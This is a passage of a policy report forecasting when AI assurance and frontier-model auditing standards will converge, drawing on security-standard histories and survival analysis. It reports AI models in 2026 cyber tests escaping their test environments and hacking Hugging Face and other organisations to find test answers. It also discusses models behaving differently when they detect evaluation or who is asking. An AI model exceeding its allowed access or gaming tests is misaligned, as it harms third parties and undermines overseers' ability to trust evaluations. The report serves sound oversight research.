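The two breaches suggest that an incident speeds agreement most when, on the day it becomes public, someone has already drafted requirements that a company could fail to meet, and someone has the power to impose them on companies without their consent.

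| Standard | Draft existed at disclosure | Who could impose it | Time from disclosure to adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Requirements | Yes, nearly finished | Browser makers | 3 months |
| Network security rules for certificate authorities | No | Browser makers | 11 months |
| Certificate Transparency | No | Browser makers | 22 months |
| New York rules for credit reporting companies | Yes, in force for banks | State regulator | 10 months |
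| US standard for all holders of personal data | Competing bills only | Nobody | None |

The first three rows give the clearest comparison because the incident and the enforcers were the same and only the state of the draft differed. The effect of enforcement is harder to isolate because the one case without an enforcer also had no agreed draft. The New York rules took almost as long as the network security rules even though the regulator had a text, so public rule-making seems to have a minimum length.

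Five rows from two incidents make the claim worth testing but do not establish it. A fair test would start with the largest breaches of each year, record whether a draft standard and an enforcer existed for each, and only then look up whether a standard followed. Starting from successful standards would introduce survivorship bias.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. The break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the models out two days later. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging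 Face*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe such activity the company has identified. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

Other disclosures followed. Anthropic reported that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and added a fourth case by September. Meta disclosed that a model had reached the internet during a test and hacked a company. Google confirmed, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Meta and Google had both hired the testing firm Irregular, which said Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. In September the Australian government announced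 that an OpenAI agent had entered a public health-statistics portal in June, without reaching personal data. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) and Mascellino's report cover these cases.

Evaluators outside the companies had trouble too. In August, Britain's AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. Assessors therefore need rules for containing the models they test, as well as criteria for judging them.

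### What followed, and what had already begun

| Date in 2026 | Response | When the work began |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI tightens the security of its test environment | After the incident |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July |
| 23 July | AISI reports that the international network has finished its evaluation guidance | Before the incident |
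| 28 July | Nvidia launches the Open Secure AI Alliance | Unclear |
| 3 August | The White House finishes a framework for voluntary tests of hacking ability | Ordered on 2 June |
| August | AISI pauses its riskiest cyber tests | After its own incident |
| 9 September | California's governor signs two laws on AI auditors | Bill introduced in February 2025 |
| 18 September | Over 100 researchers and practitioners publish conditions for embedded evaluators | After the incident |
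| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models and delays a release | After the incident |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | After the incident |
| October | US agencies publish voluntary practices for such incidents | Unclear, probably after the incident |

The only laws in the table are California's, and legislators had been working on them long before the incident. The state Senate passed SB 813 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed an audit law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The Transparency Coalition also says that state lawmakers in general had been at work long before the incident.

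The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the bill, but the bill would not have required companies to report that incident, because it exempts events during structured testing from reporting.

Officials met the June order's deadline for the White House framework, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government did not disclose the document, its metrics or a starting date. Outside auditors therefore cannot use the framework as a standard.

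The companies and evaluators were the fastest to change their practices. The AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to make three changes before resuming its riskiest tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of those tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Each organisation changed its own practices, and outsiders cannot yet check the changes against a common standard.

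The September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), comes closer to such a text. It responds to company leaders' calls for embedded evaluators. Its signatories want evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. An outsider could check these conditions, but they cover the evaluators' independence, not the developers' safety, and the signatories cannot impose them on anyone.

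The incidents may also have increased the number of separate efforts. Cawley (2026) notes in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the alliance writes its own security practices, frontier developers could have one more set to reconcile with the others.

### Applying the claim to AI

In July 2026, auditors of frontier models could draw on company policies, the British list of possible practices and the EU's code, but they had no draft standard against which a company could fail an audit. When DigiNotar's breach became public, the certificate authorities already had a draft standard ready for final revision.

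Enforcement is weak as well, though less so than in the Equifax case. AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audit duty does not start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are small for the frontier developers subject to that duty, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, according to Senator McNerney's office. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act's original timetable, it could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, but it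 has no common thresholds to enforce.

No government or company can cut off a frontier developer the way browser makers cut off DigiNotar when they stopped trusting its certificates. Large cloud companies could refuse to host a developer's models, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon build frontier models themselves, so they would be judging competitors or business partners.

If the claim is right, the 2026 incidents should have started work on a standard, but they should not by themselves lead to a first text for frontier auditing before January 2028, about eighteen months after OpenAI's disclosure. The claim is wrong, or at least too strict, if the signatories of the White House accord publish criteria before then that one of them could fail, and nobody has the power to impose those criteria.

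### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

An incident's effect on agreement is the difference between the date a standard was adopted and the date it would have been adopted without the incident. Nobody can observe the second date, and comparing progress before and after the incident can overstate the effect. The forum worked on the Baseline Requirements for about 28 months without adopting them, then adopted them less than three months after the breach. But the text was already close to completion and would probably have passed soon anyway.

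A related mistake is to credit an incident with everything that happens afterwards. A simple list of responses to the Hugging Face incident would include the European quality-management standard EN 18286, which also came out in July 2026, although the Commission had requested it in May 2023. California's governor signs most bills in September and October, so the date of a law signed then is weak evidence that the July incident prompted it.

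Incidents and standards can also have the same cause. As models became better at hacking, the White House ordered tests of that ability in June, and OpenAI's own tests of it led to the July break-in. Agreement might therefore speed up after an incident even if the incident had no effect on it. People who promote a standard or a bill also have an incentive to connect it with a recent incident, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act did.

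### How much weight an incident deserves

The DigiNotar breach gives a rough upper limit on how much an incident can speed agreement. The forum had hoped to make the requirements auditable from June 2011 and was already late when the breach became public at the end of August. It adopted them about three months later. If it would otherwise have taken between three and twelve months, the breach saved between zero and nine months, with a midpoint of four and a half.

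A future AI incident would save that much only if it met both conditions. Incidents seem likely enough, since four developers and a government institute disclosed some between July and September. It is much less certain that a failable draft will be waiting for adoption, and that someone will have the power to impose it, when the next one becomes public. California's working groups may write such a draft, and state or European authorities may acquire the means to enforce it. An even chance is a reasonable assumption, and it gives an expected saving of

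0.5 × 4.5 ≈ 2 months.

Incidents should therefore take about two months off the forecast for a first text in frontier auditing, compared with a year for legal mandates. If a draft appears and an enforcer adopts it before the next serious incident, the reduction for incidents should rise towards nine months.

An incident would probably not change how long developers take to agree on a shared text. After the Equifax breach, a national standard failed partly because legislators could not settle an old dispute about whose rules should prevail, and developers' disagreement over thresholds is similar. An incident could also harden that disagreement if each company concludes that its own new controls are the right model.

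The forecast for organisational assurance needs no adjustment either. The field already has published standards and accredited certifiers, and the 2026 incidents happened during experiments by frontier developers and their testers, not while ordinary companies were using AI. A serious failure at a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a closer parallel to DigiNotar, which browsers trusted under a system that already required annual audits.

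## Whether AI changes faster than standards can

Standards committees take years to write a text, and the models they write about change within months. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of that change, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

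### Eleven doublings

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a 27-hour horizon does not work for 27 hours. The human times also come from newcomers, who need longer than people who already know the project.

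An average internet standard in Huitema's sample took 3 years and 4 months, or 40 months. At METR's rate that cycle contains

40 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 11.1 doublings, and 2^11.1 ≈ 2,200.

If the trend held, the best models would go from 27-hour tasks at the committee's first meeting to tasks of about 60,000 hours at publication, or roughly thirty years of full-time work for one person. The table compares this with shorter intervals and with a doubling time of seven months, close to the pace from 2019 to 2025.

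| Interval | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reassessment | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Annual audit | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| EN 18286, request to publication (38 months) | about 1,500 times | about 43 times |
| Internet standard (40 months) | about 2,200 times | about 52 times |

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would leave between ten and twelve doublings in the cycle, whereas the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this bias remains untested.

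Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, difficulty rises almost regularly with length, so recent doublings are easier to compare with one another than with early ones.

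A bigger doubt is that the horizon may not reflect ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check most of the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, it estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, but one of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, which is 133 times shorter. It also finds that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly. Naam calculated the 26.7 hours by converting scores from a general capability index, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But the gap is so large that eleven doublings probably overstates how much models improve at messy work in one cycle.

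Other evidence points to a faster pace. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

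### Why the number does not make a standard obsolete

A standard becomes obsolete when its requirements depend on something that is no longer true. Most requirements don't depend on the length of task a model can complete. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people, which makes as much sense for a weak model as for a strong one.

The internet's addressing system, IPv4, dates from 1981, when the network had a few hundred computers. Its rules for labelling and forwarding data still work with billions of devices, but growth has made one fixed number in the specification, the length of an address, too small.

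The doubling time can be used to estimate how long a numerical limit in an AI standard would last. If a committee set a limit at ten times the horizon of today's best model, models would reach it after 3.3 doublings, or twelve months. A limit set at a hundred times today's horizon would last two years. For a limit to last through a 40-month cycle, the committee would have to set it at more than 2,000 times the horizon of any model it could test.

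### Requirements that age fast and slowly

The parts of a standard that depend on what models or attackers can do go out of date quickly, while those that govern the relationship between a company and its assessors last longer. Existing AI schemes contain both kinds of provision.

| Requirement | Example | Why it ages at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Specific tests (fast) | METR's task collection | Models learn to solve nearly all of the tasks |
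| Thresholds (fast) | OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Every later model is past it too |
| Lists of attacks (fast) | Manipulated prompts and poisoned data in the draft SOC 2 guidance | Attackers invent new methods |
| Independence (slow) | The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings | The conflict of interest is the same for any model |
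| Access (slow) | Employee-like access for embedded assessors | Assessors always need to see what staff see |
| Record-keeping (slow) | The Illinois law's rules on audit records | A later reviewer always needs the evidence |
| Reporting (slow) | METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings | Readers always need to know what is missing |

OpenAI published its threshold in its present form in April 2025, and only three months later, as a precaution, it began treating a new product as having reached that threshold. The threshold still served its purpose, because crossing it triggered stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can no longer use it to distinguish its later models from one another. The EU's code for general-purpose models handles this better, because it requires companies to keep one tier of risk beyond their current model, so they have to set new thresholds as their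 models improve.

Requirements that age slowly are not necessarily easier to agree on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators embedded at Anthropic have the right to publish and about the same access as the company's own risk teams, while Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive material. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that reserving the right to redact defeats the purpose from the start, and that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, expects evaluators who share an office with the staff to lose their independence.

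METR's assessment of Anthropic soon put similar terms into practice. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chiodo's worry was therefore reasonable, but METR could publish its main conclusions and had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. A standard could copy that clause almost word for word, and it would still make sense in ten years.

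A committee could make its standard last by including only requirements of this kind. The result would resemble ISO/IEC 42001, which an organisation can fully comply with even if its model is dangerous. Assessors need tests and thresholds to judge the model itself, so a useful standard for frontier auditing has to include them even though they will soon be out of date.

### Tests that lose their validity

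METR's own tests have become outdated quickly. It replaced its first task collection with a larger one after November 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger one as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost everything in it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this makes measurements imprecise. Cotra estimates one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An auditor enforcing a 24-hour limit could not tell from that result whether the model had crossed it.

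The cause is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours, and the uncertainty was often a factor of two in each direction. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then had to add harder tasks, and timing people on those is more expensive. Any standard that named a particular test would have the same problem, and its owner would need a supply of replacement tests.

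Harder tasks do not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, describes two studies with different results. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better in scenarios it recognised as artificial, and took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. An auditor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests than in real use.

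Models also respond to who is asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the identity of the supposed user. The study covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models, according to High Learning Rate's *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026). The average effects were small but statistically significant. When the supposed user worked at an AI lab, the models tended to reason longer and more critically and to answer more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this and that the field does not know how to solve the problem.

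Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points hold, because tests before release can find a danger early, and samples from real use can show whether those tests were realistic. A standard would need both kinds of evidence, though sampling raises privacy questions that testing does not.

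Tests stay useful longer when their questions are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated one of Google's smaller models on previously unused prompts from MLCommons's safety benchmark. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the two sides approved the code, then sent the encrypted prompts and model weights into a secure area of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google never saw the questions, so it could not train on them, and AVERI never held the weights. This method prevents companies from preparing for the questions, but a capable model could still notice that they look like a test.

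### Designs for a moving target

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit happens at one moment, while the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour keep changing. They therefore propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would continuously track anything that can change overnight, such as how the model responds through its public interface.

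Each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when one of them failed. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses requests for help with weapons as long as a particular filter is running. If the company replaced the filter, the finding would expire that day. This is stricter than the "bridge letter" in SOC 2, which the company writes itself, and it would prevent the outdated certificates that accumulated under the Common Criteria. But because the company knows about the change before anyone else does, the scheme would work only if auditors had permanent access or the company were required to tell them. Customers would also need a public register to see which findings were still valid.

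Another design separates a stable core from annexes that the standard's owner can revise often. FIPS 140-2, the American standard for cryptographic modules, worked this way. NIST listed the approved algorithms in annexes and updated them many times, while the main text stayed essentially the same from 2001 until its successor appeared in 2019. An AI standard could put independence, access and reporting in the core, and tests and attack lists in an annex. The owner would need authority to change the annex without a full vote. Frequent revision would be awkward in Europe, where a new version has no legal effect until the Commission references it in the Official Journal. This took about three months for EN 18286, so each version of a quarterly annex would be out of date by the time it took legal effect.

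Frequent reassessment deals with changes in the model but does not update the standard's text. AIUC-1 already involves quarterly retesting, and GovAI recommends detailed reports on frontier developers at least quarterly. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows 1.8 times between quarterly tests, compared with ten times between annual audits. Testing can probably keep up, although a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and writing new tests takes longer.

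HTML, the language of web pages, no longer has fixed versions. The World Wide Web Consortium used to publish numbered editions, such as HTML5 in 2014. WHATWG, a group that people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded in 2004, dropped version numbers in 2011 and has since edited a single "living standard". A change generally needs tests and the support of at least two browser makers. In 2019 the consortium agreed to stop publishing a competing version, so HTML now has one shared standard even though its text keeps changing.

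Auditors could cite a living standard like HTML by naming the revision they used, since WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of each one. Choosing the editors would be harder. Browser makers control HTML, and they have a reason to correct a bad change because it soon breaks web pages. If frontier developers edited their own audit standard, weakening it would break nothing and would save them money. A living standard for frontier auditing would therefore need editors who do not work for the developers. Companies would also need notice of each change so that a sudden revision did not make them fail an audit.

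### Whether AI can shorten the cycle

AI could draft clauses, sort comments and look for contradictions between texts. Nobody appears to have measured how much time this saves a standards committee. Huitema's averages give a rough limit. Internet standards spent about 34 of the 40 months in the working group and around three and a half in editing and publication. If AI halved the time spent on editing and publication, the cycle would shorten by less than two months, or about half a doubling.

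Large time savings would have to come from the working group, where much of the time goes to waiting and disagreement. An AI assistant might have followed up on the unanswered question that held up one of the documents in Huitema's sample. It could also have helped the European committee work through the 1,288 comments on EN 18286, although national members would still have had to decide which to accept. Where companies disagree about a threshold because it would delay their products, faster drafting would produce more proposals without resolving the disagreement.

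Testing is a better candidate, because much of the work is software. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, for human reviewers to check. But replacing worn-out tests means designing new ones, and models are still poor at this. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. That could change quickly, since models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

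For now, AI speeds up developers more than standards committees. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress there, whereas faster drafting would probably shorten the standards cycle by only a few per cent. This forecast therefore leaves the time to a first text unchanged. It also leaves the time to consistent results unchanged, because assessors need good new tests more than they need speed.

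### Milestones that a field can lose

A first standard counts only as long as a company can fail it. A standard that relied on a fixed capability test could stop meeting that condition within a year or two, once every model got the same score, while one about independence, access and records would meet it for decades.

A shared text is more fragile because its owners may revise at different speeds. If the owners of two schemes accept each other's results in 2028, and one then adds a new test for AI agents every quarter while the other revises every five years, the two certificates would cover different things within a year. The slower owner would have to speed up, or the faster one would stop accepting its results. Members of the Common Criteria cut back recognition of each other's certificates in 2014 for a similar reason, to make the ones they still recognized easier to compare.

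If audit findings lapse when a model changes, a scheme can lose majority use without any company leaving it. Suppose all twelve frontier developers with safety policies have audits, and each releases a major model every 13 weeks. If reassessment takes two weeks, each developer has a valid audit 85 per cent of the time, so about ten audits are valid on a typical day. If it takes eight weeks, each has a valid audit only 38 per cent of the time, so four or five are valid, below the seven needed for a majority. Majority use therefore depends on the speed of reassessment as well as the number of companies that agree to it. Organisational assurance is less exposed to this problem because its certificates cover a management system and stay valid when a company changes models.

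Consistent results are the easiest milestone to lose in frontier auditing because they depend on tests that stop being useful over time. Two auditors may agree while a test is new, then disagree once it saturates and each picks a different replacement. The two-assessor experiment could also miss a loss of consistency because it gives both assessors the same file. Transluce's result suggests that two assessors who questioned a model themselves, under different names, might get different answers.

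## Calculating a forecast for AI assurance standards

The histories of security and internet standards provide twelve cases with known dates, enough for a rough statistical forecast. The calculation starts from how quickly those cases reached each milestone. It then allows for the three years that have already passed without agreement on AI assurance standards, and adjusts for dominant companies, legal mandates and incidents. The resulting probabilities are this report's own estimates.

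### Twelve cases

The table gives the years from the start of each clock. A plus sign marks a case that was still unfinished in December 2026, and a dash marks a milestone with no usable date. Similarity is scored out of 8 on the four features used earlier (who pays, the gain from sameness, what assessors measure, and the pace of change). The first score is for organisational assurance and the second is for frontier model auditing.

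| Case | Clock starts | First text | Shared text | Majority use | Consistent results | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security certification | Feb 1995 | 3 | 10.7 | 31.8+ | 31.8+ | 7 / 5 |
| Audits of service companies | Apr 1992 | 7 | 34.7+ | 34.7+ | 34.7+ | 7 / 5 |
| US defence suppliers (CMMC) | Mid-2019 | 0.6 | 7.4+ | 7.4+ | – | 7 / 5 |
| Payment card security | 2001 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 (largest merchants) | – | 6 / 4 |
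| Evaluation of secure products | May 1982 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 12 (US government) | 44.6+ | 5 / 5 |
| Cryptographic modules | Jan 1994 | 0 | 25.2 | 32.9+ | 32.9+ | 5 / 5 |
| Web certificate authorities | Spring 2009 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | – | 5 / 3 |
| TLS 1.3 | Apr 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7 | – | 1 / 2 |
| IPv6 | Dec 1995 | – | – | 30.3 (Google's users) | – | 1 / 2 |
| HTML | 2004 | – | 15 | – | – | 1 / 2 |
| Unix | 1988 | – | 6 | – | – | 1 / 2 |
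| Clipper Chip | 1994 | 0 | Never | Never | Never | 1 / 2 |

Where the sources give a range, such as the three to four years that the card companies took, the table uses the midpoint. It counts the certificate authorities' time from when their forum began work, because counting from the forum's public draft would give only seven months. TLS 1.3 had no rival, so the table uses its publication date as the date of its shared text. The table omits the European standard EN 18286 because that standard belongs to AI assurance, the field the table is meant to forecast.

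The similarity scores are less reliable than they look because only information security and internet protocols were scored before anyone looked at durations. The other assurance schemes were scored afterwards, and knowing how long a scheme took makes it easy to find reasons why it was or wasn't like AI. The main calculation therefore counts every case equally and uses the scores only in a later check.

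### The survival curve for a shared text

Medical researchers also have unfinished cases, because a trial can end while some patients are still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses data from cancer patients to explain the usual solution, the Kaplan-Meier curve. The curve *S*(*t*) estimates the probability that the event has not happened by time *t*. Here the event is agreement on a shared text, so "survival" means that a field is still divided.

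The formula is

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all event times up to *t*,

where *n* is the number of cases still divided and under observation just before an event time, and *d* is the number that agree at that time. An unfinished case counts in *n* until its observation ends and then drops out.

Eleven of the twelve cases have an entry for the shared text. The calculation goes through them in order of duration.

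| Years | What happens | *n* | 1 − *d*/*n* | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Certificate authorities agree | 11 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 3.5 | Card companies agree | 10 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| 4.3 | TLS 1.3 published | 9 | 0.889 | 0.727 |
| 6 | Unix groups merge | 8 | 0.875 | 0.636 |
| 7.4 | CMMC drops out, unfinished | – | – | 0.636 |
| 10.7 | ISO/IEC 27001 published | 6 | 0.833 | 0.530 |
| 15 | HTML groups agree | 5 | 0.800 | 0.424 |
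| 16.4 | Common Criteria recognition | 4 | 0.750 | 0.318 |
| 25.2 | Cryptographic requirements merge | 3 | 0.667 | 0.212 |

The method counts an unfinished case only up to its current age. CMMC is in *n* at six years but not at 10.7, because nobody knows whether it will still lack a shared text at that age. The Clipper Chip stays in *n* to the end. Clark and colleagues warn that the method is valid only if dropping out carries no information about what would have happened next. Removing an abandoned scheme would break that condition, since people stopped watching it because it failed.

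The median, where the curve first falls to 0.5 or below, is 15 years. Beyond that point the curve is of little use because only four cases remain. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting a curve off once fewer than five cases remain. The forecast can run to 2036 under that rule, but not much further.

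### Allowing for the years already passed

Organisational assurance has gone three years without a shared text, so any chance of agreeing in under three years has already gone. The probability of agreement within the next *s* years, given that a field is still divided after *t* years, is

1 − *S*(*t* + *s*)/*S*(*t*).

At three years *S* is 0.909. By the end of 2028 the field will be five years old, and *S*(5) is 0.727, so the probability is

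1 − 0.727/0.909 = 20 per cent.

The same calculation gives 30 per cent by the end of 2031 and 42 per cent by the end of 2036. Ten of the eleven cases were still divided after three years, and two of those ten reached agreement before their fifth year. Frontier model auditing is about two months older but has identical figures, because no case reached agreement between those two ages.

### Adjusting for companies, mandates and incidents

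AI differs from the average case, and statisticians have a simple way to represent that. If something makes agreement *k* times as likely at every moment, the new curve is the old one raised to the power *k*. *A Review of Statistical Failure Time Models* illustrates the rule with metal specimens: one that faces double the risk throughout has a survival probability equal to the square of the ordinary specimen's. For the forecast, the formula becomes

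1 − [*S*(*t* + *s*)/*S*(*t*)]^*k*.

| Probability of a shared text by the end of | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 2031 | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 2036 | 24% | 42% | 66% |

For organisational assurance, the earlier findings point to a *k* between 0.5 and 1. Concentration and incidents gave no reason to expect faster agreement, and the EU's mandate produced a second text, EN 18286, beside ISO/IEC 42001. This forecast uses 0.75, which gives 15, 23 and 33 per cent. It counts the milestone as reached if ISO/IEC 42001 and at least one of its main rivals accept each other's results. That is lenient, but the table is equally lenient on information security, where SOC 2 never joined the shared text.

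The range for frontier auditing needs to be wider, from 0.5 to 2, with a central value of 1. Having few developers helps in principle, but each could lose a lot if a rival's thresholds became the standard, and nobody can break a deadlock. A value of 2 would be reasonable if a government board gained the authority to choose between proposals.

Lawyers disagree about whether American state laws already amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the "substantially harmonized" laws of California, New York and Illinois create a national compliance standard in practice. Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, describe an emerging patchwork, though their comparison of the laws supports both descriptions. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a $500 million revenue threshold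 for large developers. But Illinois and California set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while New York sets it at 100. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California gives them 15 days.

A company can meet all three reporting rules by following the strictest. That won't work for audits, because only Illinois requires them and each developer sets its own risk thresholds in its published framework. The laws have harmonised who must comply and roughly what they must publish, but not what an auditor should accept, so they do not justify a *k* above 1.

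### The first text for frontier auditing

Frontier auditing still has no document with requirements that a company could fail. The twelve cases are little help in forecasting when it will get one. Nine have a dated first text, but only TLS 1.3 and the service company audits took longer than the 3.1 years that frontier auditing has already taken. One of those two produced its first text within the following two years, which gives frontier auditing a 50 per cent chance of having one by the end of 2028, but a sample of two is too small to rely on.

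The earlier findings offer another route. An average internet standard takes 40 months. Commercial conflict adds about eight, the middle of Simcoe's range. The small number of companies saves about nine months, legal mandates twelve, and incidents two:

40 + 8 − 9 − 12 − 2 = 25 months.

The sensible date to count from is 29 September 2026, when the signatories of the White House accord promised to meet and set standards. That makes the middle estimate for convergence the end of October 2028.

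To turn a middle estimate into dated probabilities, suppose that the text is equally likely to appear in any month in which it has not yet appeared. Suppose also that one field in ten never writes such a text. All nine dated cases did, but a field that failed would have left few records. After *m* months the probability is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.5^(*m*/25)).

That gives a 47 per cent chance by the end of 2028 (27 months), 74 per cent by the end of 2031 (63 months) and 87 per cent by the end of 2036 (123 months). Assuming a constant monthly chance probably overstates the likelihood in the first year, when committees are still organising themselves.

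Auditors will start work before they have common criteria. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories met the administration's AI task force and then agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to each have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

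Auditors under the Illinois law must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Levi and colleagues, and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explaining each deviation. An auditor can therefore fail a company. On a lenient reading of the milestone, the statute is the first text, and frontier auditing reached the milestone on 6 July 2026. On a strict reading, it does not count, because a developer that set weak thresholds and kept to them could pass. The law might still lead to a text that does count, because "generally accepted" standards for auditing frontier safety do not exist yet and an auditor who has to sign a report will want some.

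Frontier auditing needs a first text before it can have a shared one. The durations behind the survival curve include the time to a first text, but most fields had one by their fourth year and frontier auditing does not. Multiplying the curve's 20, 30 and 42 per cent by the chance of a first text gives 9, 22 and 36 per cent. This correction is crude and probably errs on the low side. The figure for 2036 would be 21 per cent with *k* at 0.5 and 57 per cent with *k* at 2.

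### Majority use and consistent results

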